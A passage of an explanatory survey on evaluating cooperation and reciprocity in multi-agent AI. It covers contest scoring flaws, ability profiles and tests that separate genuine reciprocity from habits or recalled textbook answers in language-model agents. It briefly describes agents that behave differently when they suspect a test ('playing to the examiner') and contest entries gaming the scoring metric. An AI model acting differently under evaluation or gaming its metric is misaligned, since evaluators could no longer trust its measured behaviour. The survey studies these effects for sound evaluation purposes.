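An entry could win like this because the total was an average. Trivedi and colleagues found that the top two teams did extremely well in a few environments and very badly in others. Environments with more scenarios also count for more in the average. Nine of the 22 public scenarios were in Clean Up and only three in Allelopathic Harvest. Suppose an entry scores 1.5 in every Clean Up scenario and 0.7 in all the others. Its average over the 22 scenarios is 1.03, which is above the best baseline. If each environment counts equally, its average is 0.90, which is below that baseline.

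Scores in the contest also had no upper limit, so a scenario with a weak baseline could have a large effect on an entry's average. In the example above, where the random agent earned 10 and the exploiter 12, an entry that earned 20 would score 5 on a fixed scale. Its average over 51 scenarios would be 0.08 higher than if it had scored 1 in that scenario.

To check whether unusual episodes had decided the ranking, the organisers discarded the top and bottom quarters of the episodes and averaged the rest. The order of the teams stayed the same, though the gaps between them shrank. This is good evidence that the winner was not just lucky. It doesn't address the imbalance between environments, because testing that would have required recalculating the ranking with one environment left out at a time.

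The bots often did badly when the tested agents did well, especially when the tested agents followed hand-written rules. In the most extreme example, described earlier, two agents killed the lone outsider and then shared the land. In a milder case, in Clean Up, the bots would clean the river once a tested agent started. The tested agents lined up to recognise one another, got the bots to clean, and then left to eat apples.

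Several teams tried to distinguish their own agents from the bots. One wanted its agents to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and much less with outsiders. Another thought the ideal strategy was to cooperate with its own side and defect against the bots, but it found no reliable way to tell them apart. Per-capita return rewards this strategy because it doesn't include the bots' losses. Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that learned agents wouldn't exploit the difference between their teammates and the bots, and they hadn't accounted for hand-written agents. They concluded that they should have ranked the teams within each environment and used several measures of social welfare.

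### From tags to ability estimates

An ability profile is meant to explain why an entry scored as it did. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, estimated profiles for 26 of the contest entries, which came from 12 teams. They started from 16 tags, such as reciprocity and forgiveness, which the contest organisers had marked as present or absent in each scenario. They treat each tag as a demand, so if an entry's score drops whenever a scenario demands reciprocity, the entry is probably bad at reciprocity.

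Their model, called a measurement layout, gives each entry an ability between 0 and 1 for every demand. It also gives the entry one base chance, which takes the place of the ability wherever a demand is absent. The expected score is the product over all the demands:

expected score = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇

Here fⱼ is the entry's ability θⱼ if the scenario makes demand j, and the base chance ρ if it doesn't. The final model has seven demands. Suppose a scenario requires only reciprocity and forgiveness, and an entry has abilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for these and a base chance of 0.8. The other five demands each contribute 0.8, so the expected score is

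0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8⁵ = 0.30 × 0.328 ≈ 0.10

Multiplying means that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. With perfect forgiveness, the entry's expected score would still be only 0.16.

To fit the model, Tešić and colleagues rescaled all scores to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged them over blocks of five episodes. This gave 816 results for an entry that played 80 episodes of each scenario. The Bayesian method starts by treating all values of an ability as equally likely, then gives more weight to values that would make the observed results more likely. It produces an estimate for each ability, with an interval around it.

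Some low-scoring entries had higher estimated reciprocity than high-scoring ones. The winning team's three entries had estimates of about 0.41 or 0.42, while those of the lower-ranked Team 4 ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. Convention following showed a similar pattern. Higher-scoring entries also tended to have a higher base chance. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability. The winner's rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma fit this explanation well.

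### How far to trust an ability profile

The names of the abilities are uncertain because some tags appeared in exactly the same scenarios. This was true of the tags for time pressure, partner choice and ostracism, and of those for teaching and sanctioning. Tešić and colleagues kept one tag from each group. An entry's "time pressure" ability could therefore just as well be its skill at choosing partners, and more data from these scenarios would not make it possible to tell which.

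This left 13 distinct tags. They kept only the seven that went with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder. But a cooperative ability can matter in an easy scenario too, so some scenarios with no demands in the model may carry one of the six dropped tags. A high base chance is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an entry did well only where cooperation was unnecessary.

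The ability estimates are easy to misread because each can only be interpreted alongside the entry's base chance. With a base chance of 0.8, the expected score in a scenario with no demands is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, rather than 0.8. The table applies the model to the published estimates for three entries: one from the winning team, one from Team 4 and one from the low-scoring Team 11.

| Entry from | Base chance | Estimated reciprocity | Expected score, no demands | Expected score, reciprocity only |
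|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.824 | 0.421 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Team 4 | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Team 11 | 0.743 | 0.668 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Team 11's entry has a much higher reciprocity estimate than the winner's, but its expected score under the model is lower in scenarios that require reciprocity. Its estimate is high because it scores poorly everywhere and only slightly worse when reciprocity is required. Team 4's entry has a higher expected score than the winner's in these scenarios, so the surprising result about low and high scorers is not only due to how the estimates are calculated. A profile should therefore show expected scores as well as abilities.

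Hand-written agents also offer a rare chance to check an estimated ability, because their rules can be read. None of the winner's published rules repays cooperation with cooperation, and in Clean Up its cleaners did the reverse, yet its estimate for this ability was about 0.42. Tešić and colleagues describe an ability as the probability that an entry has the capability, but this estimate is better understood as the factor by which scores fall in scenarios with that tag. It may also reflect one environment more than a general ability. In an earlier profile that treated each environment as a demand, Trivedi and colleagues found the winner to be the weakest of eight entries in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The later model left out the environments for lack of data.

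The tags explained little for some entries, so Tešić and colleagues compared profiles only where the model accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in the test results (R² above 0.25). For two weak entries, neither the profile nor the purely predictive models they tried predicted results better than the entry's average. The published estimates cover every entry, including those below the R² threshold, so readers should check the fit before comparing estimates.

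Even a good fit would not show that a profile predicts behaviour in new scenarios. Tešić and colleagues held out a fifth of the results for testing, but they split the data by blocks of episodes, not by scenario. With 16 blocks per scenario, the data used for fitting almost certainly included every test scenario. The earlier profile is more informative here because it used one result per scenario, and a tenth of these were held out. The average squared error for the eight entries was 0.055 when predicting from each entry's mean, 0.026 with the profile and 0.013 with XGBoost, a standard prediction program that does not estimate abilities. The profile therefore captured some real patterns in the data but missed others.

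The intervals around the estimates are probably too narrow as well. Sixteen blocks from one scenario share the same bots and map, so they provide little evidence about how an entry would respond to reciprocity in other scenarios. Resampling whole scenarios would give intervals that better reflect this uncertainty. The published intervals are already wide for demands that occur in only a few scenarios. For example, the winner's forgiveness estimate of 0.79 has an interval from 0.65 to 0.95. The entries did not differ clearly in forgiveness, teaching or time pressure.

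### The Concordia contest

The 2024 contest used the same design in text and addressed some of these problems. Smith and colleagues report that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code around the model, such as the agent's memory and the questions it should consider before acting. This made the comparison between teams fair, but we can infer little from the scores about what agents built on current models can do, because Gemma 2 often lost track of its goals or failed to produce usable output.

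The five environments were a reality show with short games, friends choosing a pub, haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance. The final test had 14 held-out scenarios. Smith and colleagues scaled each score between the lowest and highest values possible in that scenario, so they didn't need an exploiter. However, an agent with uncooperative partners may be unable to reach the theoretical maximum.

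The mean score was 0.426. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario but below 0.5 in most. Fifteen agents ranked above the organisers' "rational agent" baseline on Elo, a rating system from chess based on pairwise wins and losses. Only five were clearly better than the baseline, so most of those leads were too small to be meaningful.

The ranking was also unstable. The eventual winner came fourth on Elo in the main round, and between second and thirteenth when Smith and colleagues combined the same results in four other ways. In the final round, where the five best agents and the baseline played with one another, this agent came first by every method. The agent that had led the main round on Elo came last in the final, below the baseline, although the three voting methods put it fourth of six. The tit-for-tat example showed that a change of partners can reverse a ranking, and here the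 method of combining the results also mattered.

Smith and colleagues set their tags before the contest began, which is an improvement because nobody could adjust them to fit the results. When a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of these demands lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. In the ability profiles, the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion.

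However, five environments are too few to separate the effects of eight tags. The organisers listed the tags by environment, and persuasion appears in every environment except haggling. If every scenario carries its environment's tags, the estimated effect of persuasion is just the difference between haggling and the other environments, whatever the cause. Coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in the pub environment, so their effects cannot be told apart. As in the earlier study, the profiles included only tags associated with lower scores. They covered only agents for which the model explained at least 35% of the variation. For some of the excluded agents, the model's predictions were worse than a simple average.

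There were also signs of overfitting. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the development scenarios than in the final test. Teams could submit an agent every day, and the contest received 878 submission attempts. Many teams used the public leaderboard to adjust their agents to match what seemed to work. Smith and colleagues accept that overfitting to particular scenarios, rather than a basic limit on cooperation, may explain the poor results. Some entrants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which makes the earlier scores harder to compare.

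As in 2023, some entrants tried to recognise their own side. One agent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and another changed its strategy depending on whether it expected to find such allies. They ranked 20th and 23rd on Elo out of 26, including the baseline, so the idea had not succeeded in conversation as it had in Territory.

### What to publish beside a total score

A total is useful for a quick comparison, but a reader can check it only with the following information:

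- The raw return in every scenario, with the two reference returns and the names of the agents that produced them. If the exploiter did no better than the random agent, the tester should say so and leave that scenario out of the total or find a better reference.
- Separate averages for each environment and for visitor and resident modes, along with the weight each has in the total. It is also worth giving the ranking with each environment left out in turn.
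- The bots' average return, compared with what they earn beside an idle player, and the corrected equality measure where there are several bots. Resident scenarios should be included, with enough extra episodes to make up for the small number of bots.
- A list of the partners, since the mix can decide the ranking, and at least one direct measure of behaviour for each ability that the tester claims to have measured. For reciprocity, this could be the reciprocity index with the forgiveness rate beside it.
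- The agent's score on the development scenarios, the number of attempts its developers made, and whether they received any feedback from the final test.
- For an ability profile, the tags of every scenario, including tags left out of the model, and the number of scenarios behind each estimate. The tester should measure the fit on whole scenarios that the model has not seen, and give the expected score with and without each demand.

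## Telling reciprocity from a habit learned in training

An agent that meets a tit-for-tat bot does best by cooperating every time, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) points out. Training with such partners therefore rewards cooperation but gives the agent no reason to learn to reciprocate. An agent that has learned only to cooperate, or has some other habit that happens to suit the bot, will have as good a record as one that responds to its partner's conduct. (Agents built on language models may also have read about the game, but this section is about agents that learned by playing.)

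### Right action, wrong reason

Agents trained to play the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, can learn a habit that looks like skill. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained agents could play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game's built-in opponent always follows the ball, so the position of its paddle shows the ball's height. When the researchers hid the opponent but left it playing as before, the agents could no longer return the ball.

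Changing the opponent can have the same effect. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), an agent trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball. When the agent faced an opponent that tracked the ball only as it approached, it did no better than random play.

Importance maps, which show the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice, did not reveal the problem with the Pong agents. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so anyone who saw them would have concluded that the agents were attending to the right things.

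### Five explanations for one good record

A good record with a tit-for-tat bot has at least five possible explanations:

- The agent cooperates with everyone.
- It follows a rhythm that it settled into during self-play, whatever its partner does.
- It reacts to a cue that usually accompanies the partner's conduct, such as a shortage of items on the map.
- It cooperates to avoid punishment, because its partners in training punished defection.
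- It copies its partner's conduct, cooperating with partners that have cooperated and defecting against those that have defected.

Against a tit-for-tat bot, a fixed pattern of moves can look exactly like reciprocity, because the bot copies the agent's own moves. An agent that defects at the first meeting and then alternates has a reciprocity index of 1, the highest possible, even though it ignores its partner.

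An agent can also seem to reciprocate when it is only reacting to a cue that accompanies its partner's behavior. In Coins, a partner that steals the agent's coins leaves few of them in the room. An agent that then takes the partner's coins may be retaliating, or it may just have few of its own left to collect. The tester can check by removing some of the agent's coins while the partner behaves well. If the agent starts stealing, it is reacting to the shortage.

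The table shows what each explanation predicts in five tests. The recording in the last column is a partner that replays moves from an earlier episode.

| Explanation | Partner always defects | Partner starts defecting midway | New colours or layout | Known last meeting | Recording of a cooperative partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with everyone | Cooperates | No change | No change | Cooperates | Cooperates |
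| Follows a rhythm | Same rhythm | No change | No change | Same rhythm | Same rhythm |
| Reacts to a cue | Depends on the cue | Depends on the cue | Response weakens | No change | Depends on the cue |
| Avoids punishment | Defects | Defects soon afterwards | No change | Defects | Defects once it notices that nothing happens |
| Copies conduct | Defects | Defects soon afterwards | No change | Copies | Goes on copying |

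### Changing the partner or the ending

Pairing an agent with a partner that always defects shows whether the agent cooperates unconditionally, as the shared-reward agents of 2021 did. The test is less useful for ruling out the other explanations, because an agent may defect against such a partner for several reasons.

A partner that changes its behavior midway makes it easier to tell whether the agent is following a fixed pattern, provided that the change comes at a different meeting in each episode. If the change always came at the same meeting, the agent's pattern might happen to change then too. The tester can compare how often the agent cooperates in the ten meetings before and after the change with how often it does so in the same meetings of episodes where the partner stays the same.

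The test with a known last meeting is meant to show whether an agent cooperates only to avoid punishment, since nobody can punish a defection then. Agents in Melting Pot can't see when an episode will end, so the tester would have to add a signal that marks the last meeting and train the agent in episodes where the signal appears.

Without such training, cooperation in the last round is weak evidence. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used games of exactly 100 rounds but treated them as practically endless, because their small networks would not exploit the fixed length. An agent like this might cooperate in round 100 only because it cannot count that far. Testers can check whether an agent understands the signal by using it in Commons Harvest, where sparing the last apple is pointless just before the end.

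The tester should also record when the agent first defects, a measure that Jung and colleagues used for groups of language-model agents. If both players expect defection in the last meeting, cooperating in the one before can't earn later cooperation, so defection can spread backwards. An agent that defects near the end was probably cooperating for the sake of later rewards, though it may still have been responding closely to what its partner did.

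### Changing the colours: a worked example

Altering colours and layouts tests whether an agent relies on cues, but a poor result may only mean that the new version is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, addressed this problem by making most of their altered Atari games simpler. For example, they made the cars on a road stand still or removed the enemies. They tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every type of agent did worse overall than on the originals. They also had 128 people practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play it and a variation. People adapted far better than the agents, which makes it hard to blame the agents' failures on difficulty.

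Suppose the agent always appeared in blue during training and its partner in orange. The tester swaps the two colours and leaves everything else unchanged. For both the original and the swapped colours, the tester collects 200 of the agent's choices after its partner cooperates and 200 after its partner defects.

| | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the partner cooperated | 180 of 200 (90%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
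| Cooperates after the partner defected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Reciprocity index | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Rough 95% margin | ±0.08 | ±0.10 |

If p and q are the two cooperation rates, the margin for each index is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/200 + q(1 − q)/200]

The index falls by 0.50, but choices within an episode are not independent, so the margin depends on the number of episodes. If all the choices were independent, the margin would be about ±0.12, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If each condition's 200 choices come from only ten episodes, and the agent settles on one response per condition in each episode, the margin is about ±0.55, and the result could be due to chance. With 50 episodes, even this worst case would give a margin of only about ±0.25.

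Both rates are now close to one half, which suggests that the agent no longer recognises what its partner is doing. Rates of 95% and 85% would also give an index of 0.10, but they would suggest that the agent cooperates by default when unsure. The tester should also check that the agent still collects items and meets its partner as often as before. If it does not, the new colours have disrupted its play in general, and the fall in the index is weak evidence about reciprocity.

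The colours that the tester changes should have no meaning in the game. Swapping the colours of the items, so that red stands for cooperation and green for defection, would be a mistake. Suppose an agent matches colours, collecting green 90% of the time after its partner collected green and 30% of the time after its partner collected red. After the swap, it cooperates 70% of the time after cooperation and 10% of the time after defection, so its index is still 0.60. Another agent might judge its partner by the reward it received but still take green to mean cooperation. Its index would fall to −0.60, even though it still judges its partner correctly.

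### Replaying a recorded partner

A replay separates an agent that copies its partner from one that cooperates to influence its partner more cleanly than any of the tests so far. The tester records a partner's moves in one episode and plays them back in another, so the partner behaves like a live one but no longer responds to the agent. An agent that merely copies will go on copying, while one that cooperates to keep its partner cooperating should stop once it notices that its own moves make no difference.

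Replaying a partner's moves exactly, in an otherwise identical episode, cannot show whether an agent is reciprocating or following a habit, because the agent has no way to tell the recording from the live partner. Iizuka and Ikegami's *Adaptability and Diversity in Simulated Turn-taking Behaviour* evolved pairs of simulated robots to take turns getting behind each other, then replaced one robot with a recording of its path. The other robot behaved exactly as before until the recording was slightly disturbed. Robots with irregular movements then lost their coordination with the recording and could not regain it, while those with a regular rhythm often coped. The regular robots also kept their old pattern when they met new partners, which suggests that coping with a recording can be a sign of rigidity.

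In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the tester can disturb play by forcing the agent to defect. Suppose the recording contains 50 cooperative moves and the tester forces a defection at meeting 10. A live tit-for-tat bot would retaliate at meeting 11, but the recording still plays cooperative moves. If the agent cooperates from then on, it earns 152 points in total. If it learns that defection goes unpunished and defects at every remaining meeting, it earns 232.

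Without retaliation, the recorded partner also cooperates more often than the live bot. To correct for this, the tester can force defections at random meetings in both live and replayed episodes, and use recordings from other episodes that include such defections. Retaliation is then equally common in both, but in the replay it doesn't depend on what the agent has just done.

Replaying a partner's movements on a map can fail because the recorded partner may head for an item that the agent has already taken. An easier method is to record only whether the partner cooperated at each meeting and have a puppet bot carry out those choices. The bot can then navigate the map normally while its social behaviour stays fixed.

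A test can also offer a responsive and an unresponsive partner in the same episode. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) trained pairs of agents that move along a circle and receive a signal when they cross something. Each agent has a "shadow" that moves with it at a fixed distance. When an agent crosses its partner's shadow, it receives a signal but the partner does not. Agents rewarded only for curiosity did not learn to prefer their partner, but agents rewarded for mutual responses, such as imitating and being imitated, did. Agents can therefore learn to seek out a responsive partner, though these agents had a special reward for doing so.

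An agent that keeps cooperating with a recording is harder to interpret than one that stops. It may be copying, or it may be trying to influence its partner without having learned that some partners do not respond. Training with some unresponsive partners would remove this doubt, but the test would then need new unresponsive partners.

### Learning methods meant to produce reciprocity

Agents that learn only from their own reward usually end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method, LOLA, in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two players' expected rewards, and θ₁ and θ₂ the numbers that determine their policies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if its partner were fixed. A LOLA agent instead increases

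V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step and η is its size. This step depends on θ₁, so the agent can benefit from making cooperation more rewarding for its partner. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the researchers were surprised when LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) shows why ordinary learning tends not to preserve reciprocity. The players can simulate each other before they choose. When a partner reciprocates almost perfectly, an ordinary learner moves towards cooperating unconditionally, which removes the partner's incentive to cooperate. With ordinary learning, cooperation began to decline after a few hundred learning steps, but it remained stable for 1,000 steps when the players anticipated each other's learning.

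Anticipating a partner's learning can also lead to exploitation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), agents trained to shape their partners' learning reduced their own cooperation sooner and by more when the partner started out more cooperative, whereas a reciprocator would reduce it later and by less.

Weis and colleagues trained agents to cooperate without an explicit model of how their partner learns. The agents played half their training games with another learning agent and half with fixed strategies chosen at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out which partner they had from its moves. They learned to cooperate with each other, but agents that trained without the fixed strategies, or were given information identifying their partner,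 ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues trace this cooperation to extortion, which means cooperating just enough to make a partner cooperate more while keeping the larger share of the reward. They first trained an agent against fixed strategies until it could find the best reply during an episode. A new agent then learned to extort it. In one version, the extortionist earned about 1.25 points per round, compared with the 1 point each player would have earned from mutual cooperation. When two extortionists trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, but with one of the two learning methods, some pairs later went back to defecting.

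In tests with particular fixed strategies, the agents identified their partner and switched to the best reply within the episode, which is good evidence that they were not following a fixed rhythm. Depleted items cannot explain the switch either, because the game has no map and the agents see only moves and rewards. But the test strategies came from the same family as those in training, each defined by five numbers. A harder test would use a partner that changes strategy midway, or a grim bot that tolerates two defections before defecting permanently. Agents that learn this skill perfectly will also exploit harmless partners.

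Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built the switch between cooperation and punishment by hand. Their agent learns one policy that values its partner's reward and another that tries to reduce it. It estimates the partner's reward by imagining itself in the partner's place. During play it keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator:

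new total = max(0, old total + expected value − actual value)

When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total to zero and cooperates again. For example, if the agent expects 3 points from a cooperator, gets 0 from a defector and has a threshold of 5, it starts punishing after the second defection.

The version that always cooperates earned 0.7 points per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an ordinary learner, which earned 3.7. With the switch, the two players' combined reward reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 when two ordinary learners played each other. In one experiment, the switching agent had finished training before it met the ordinary learner. But the ordinary learner kept learning, so the result mainly shows that the agent can teach a partner to cooperate, which would not work on a bot that always defects.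 The switch made no clear difference in a small version of Clean Up, where the combined reward was 16 with it and 18 without it, a gap well within the variation between runs.

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied reciprocity through reputation, where an agent helps others according to what third parties report about them. Their agent learned when to help and what to report in a population with fixed rules, and earned 99% of the reward available under full cooperation. When the task required treating others differently, agents trained with four standard methods learned to treat everyone the same. Such unconditional behaviour is a common result of training, which supports treating it as a serious rival explanation to reciprocity. The agent was tested in the same population it learned in, so the experiment does not show how it would treat strangers with different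 rules.

*Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) comes closer to testing agents with strangers, using five Melting Pot tasks in which the test partners are ones the agents did not meet in training. Even so, we would also need to measure the agents' behaviour directly before attributing a higher return on these tasks to reciprocity.

### The dispute over "genuine" reciprocity

On one view, an agent that passes every test with new partners and new maps does reciprocate, because reciprocity is a way of responding and the agent responds correctly in new cases. Its behavior also affects a partner in the same way whatever the reason behind it. Melting Pot takes this view in practice, since Leibo and colleagues judge agents only by their behavior in the test.

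The opposing view is that the response must also come from the agent's recognition of what its partner did. Blüml and colleagues supply the best argument for this view, although their games are not about reciprocity. Their agents chose the right actions for the wrong reasons, and this became visible only when the game changed. Any set of tests is finite, so an agent that relies on a cue may pass all of them and fail later.

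The two sides would weigh the same evidence differently:

| Evidence | If the right response is enough | If the cause must be right |
|---|---|---|
| A high index with many new partners, maps and colours | Sufficient, if the cases vary enough | Supporting evidence, since an untested cue may remain |
| An importance map that highlights the partner | Irrelevant | Weak, as Pong showed |
| Altering the agent's internal record of the partner's last move changes its choice | Unnecessary | Strong |
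| Readable rules that respond to the partner, tested in only a few games | Insufficient | Largely sufficient |

Ordinary records of play cannot show what caused an agent's choices, so Han and colleagues use their strategy labels only to say which strategy an agent's play resembles. Delfosse and colleagues offer one way to get better evidence by building agents whose decisions pass through quantities that people can read, such as the distance between a paddle and the ball. When they removed information about the opponent's paddle, the Pong agents had to rely on the ball and coped with a hidden opponent. A similar agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma could have a readable record of whether its partner had cooperated. A tester could then reverse this record without changing anything on the screen and see whether the agent's choice changed too.

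The right response to a recorded partner, which cannot react to the agent, depends on what reciprocity means. If it means returning a partner's cooperation, an agent that keeps copying the recorded cooperation passes the test, and one that stops was only investing in future rewards. But someone who sees reciprocity as a way to sustain cooperation may prefer the agent that stops. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By that standard, stopping is evidence that the agent cooperated because of what cooperation achieved.

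Tit-for-tat learned through LOLA is hard to judge by this standard. Training produced the strategy because of its effect on partners, so training with unresponsive partners would have produced a different one. After training, though, a pure tit-for-tat policy only copies its partner's last move, and it would treat a recording exactly like a live partner. Whether such an agent cooperates to influence its partner therefore depends on whether we count its training or only what happens during the episode. A replay can test for this within the episode, but testing the role of training requires retraining the agent with unresponsive partners.

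## Language-model agents that have read about the games

An agent that learned by playing knows the Prisoner's Dilemma only as a map with red and green items, but one built on a language model has probably read about the game in textbooks, in accounts of Axelrod's tournaments and in posts that advise playing tit-for-tat. It may also have read Melting Pot's published scenario descriptions, many of which state how the bots behave and which response earns the most. An agent that has read them could recognise a grim bot after a few moves and follow the published advice, so the bot would no longer be a stranger even though the agent had never played against it.

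The tests for agents that learned by playing, such as replaying a recorded partner, also work on language models. But a tester who wants to know where a language model's behaviour comes from also has to consider the text it was trained on, and testers rarely know what a commercial model's training text included.

### Recall, imitation and playing to the examiner

Reading can produce behaviour that looks like reciprocity in at least three ways. An agent may recall the standard answer to a game it recognises. It may imitate how people behave in similar stories, for example by being generous because the prompt describes two friends. Or it may suspect a test and do what it thinks the examiner wants. Each depends on something that a tester can change:

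| Effect | What the behaviour depends on | Change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The game's name and the usual words for its moves | Rearrange the payoffs and keep the words |
| Imitation | The story around the game | Change the story and keep the payoffs |
| Playing to the examiner | Signs that somebody is testing the agent | Add or remove those signs and keep everything else |

The same agent may do all of these and reciprocate as well, so the question is how much of its behaviour survives each change.

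### When "cooperate" is the harmful move

Ong (2026) rearranged the payoffs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*. In the usual version, two prisoners who both cooperate serve one year each. The flipped version keeps the words but swaps their consequences:

| | Partner chooses "cooperate" | Partner chooses "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses "cooperate" | 3 years each | Agent 0, partner 5 |
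| Agent chooses "defect" | Agent 5, partner 0 | 1 year each |

Choosing "cooperate" now shortens the agent's own sentence whatever the partner does, and lengthens the partner's by three or four years. It is the harmful move, and "defect" is the helpful one. An agent's opening moves in the two versions show what it is responding to:

| Agent | Opening in the usual version | Opening in the flipped version |
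|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | "Cooperate" (helpful) | "Defect" (helpful) |
| Short-sighted selfish agent | "Defect" (harmful) | "Cooperate" (harmful) |
| Reciter of tit-for-tat | "Cooperate" (helpful) | "Cooperate" (harmful) |

The tester needs both versions, because the selfish agent and the reciter open the flipped one in the same way.

Suppose the partner opens with the helpful move, here labelled "defect", and then copies the agent's previous move. If the agent is a reciprocator, both players choose "defect" throughout and each serves 10 years over ten rounds. If the agent is a reciter, it opens with "cooperate", and the partner serves five years for that round. In the next round each copies the other's last move, so the agent helps and the partner retaliates. They keep alternating, and each serves 25 years in total.

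After its opening, however, the reciter answers help with help and harm with harm, because copying the other player's move works whatever the moves are called. Its reciprocity index is therefore a perfect 1. In later rounds, attempts to end mutual harm can help distinguish a reciter from a reciprocator. If both players keep choosing "cooperate" and getting three years each, a reciprocator trying to end the harm has to offer "defect". A reciter that follows the remembered advice to forgive by cooperating would prolong it.

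Ong tested GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, both now old models, with 20 runs per condition. Only the first move was recorded. The table gives the share of runs that opened with "defect", first in the usual version and then in the flipped one. In the neutral wording, the moves are X and Y, with Y replacing "defect", and players lose dollars instead of years.

| Wording | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, answering directly | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | Mistral-Nemo, answering directly |
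|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Omits the name, keeps the prisoners and the usual words | 0%, 35% | 0%, 70% | 10%, 15% | 0%, 0% |
| Neutral | 5%, 100% | 25%, 70% | 11%, 75% | 0%, 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models behaved like the reciter, and in at least some runs they cited tit-for-tat in their written reasoning. With neutral wording, they mostly opened with the helpful move in both versions, as a reciprocator would. They could evidently use the payoffs, but the familiar words interfered with this.

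Even without the name, GPT-4o recognised the prisoner's dilemma from its description and confused the flipped version with the usual one. Reasoning made this worse: the model restated part of the flipped payoffs correctly, then wrote that the defector goes free and the cooperator gets the longest sentence, which is true only of the usual version.

A first move can't show whether an agent reciprocates, because the partner hasn't done anything yet. The neutral wording changed the story and the unit of loss as well as the labels, so we don't know which change helped most. But the test needs few resources, and a tester could run it on any current model and extend it to ten rounds.

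### The same payoffs in a different story

The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* never named the game or mentioned prison, and it called the two moves blue and yellow. This makes recall less likely, although a model may still recognise the payoffs. It doesn't rule out imitation, which is hard to distinguish from success when a study compares models with people. A model could match human cooperation rates because it weighs the same considerations or because it has absorbed reports of how people play.

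*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared stories with bare payoffs on a much larger scale, using 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built from a catalogue of AI risks. Of these scenarios, 490 are Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one of these, the agent is a defence minister who must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Each game has a single round.

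In the story versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 15 models cooperated 47% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 59%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Adding the payoffs as numbers to the same stories reduced the share of choices that were best for the group by 10.6 percentage points across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for some models, including the GPT-5 family, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. When given the payoffs without a story, the models defected in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas.

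Much of the cooperation therefore depended on the story. The story may have changed the game as well as the wording, so it is too early to attribute the effect to imitation. An arms race threatens people who are not players, which gives an agent that cares about them a reason to accept limits. The agent would not have that reason if it saw only a table of payoffs. A cleaner comparison would use stories in which only the two players gain or lose.

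The 91% is also ambiguous. "Defect" is the textbook answer to a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is also what anyone would work out who cared only about their own payoff. Recall and calculation give the same result here, which is why the flipped payoffs are more informative. (Ong's models mostly opened with the helpful move under neutral wording, but they were told that the game would continue.)

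Other experiments changed the story without involving outsiders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens in the original game and 94.0% in the retold one, while the share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* concludes that the narrative did not significantly alter the core behaviour, and o1-mini did still contribute less than Llama. But the new wording reduced free riding among o1-mini agents by about a third, which is a large change if the aim is to measure a stable disposition.

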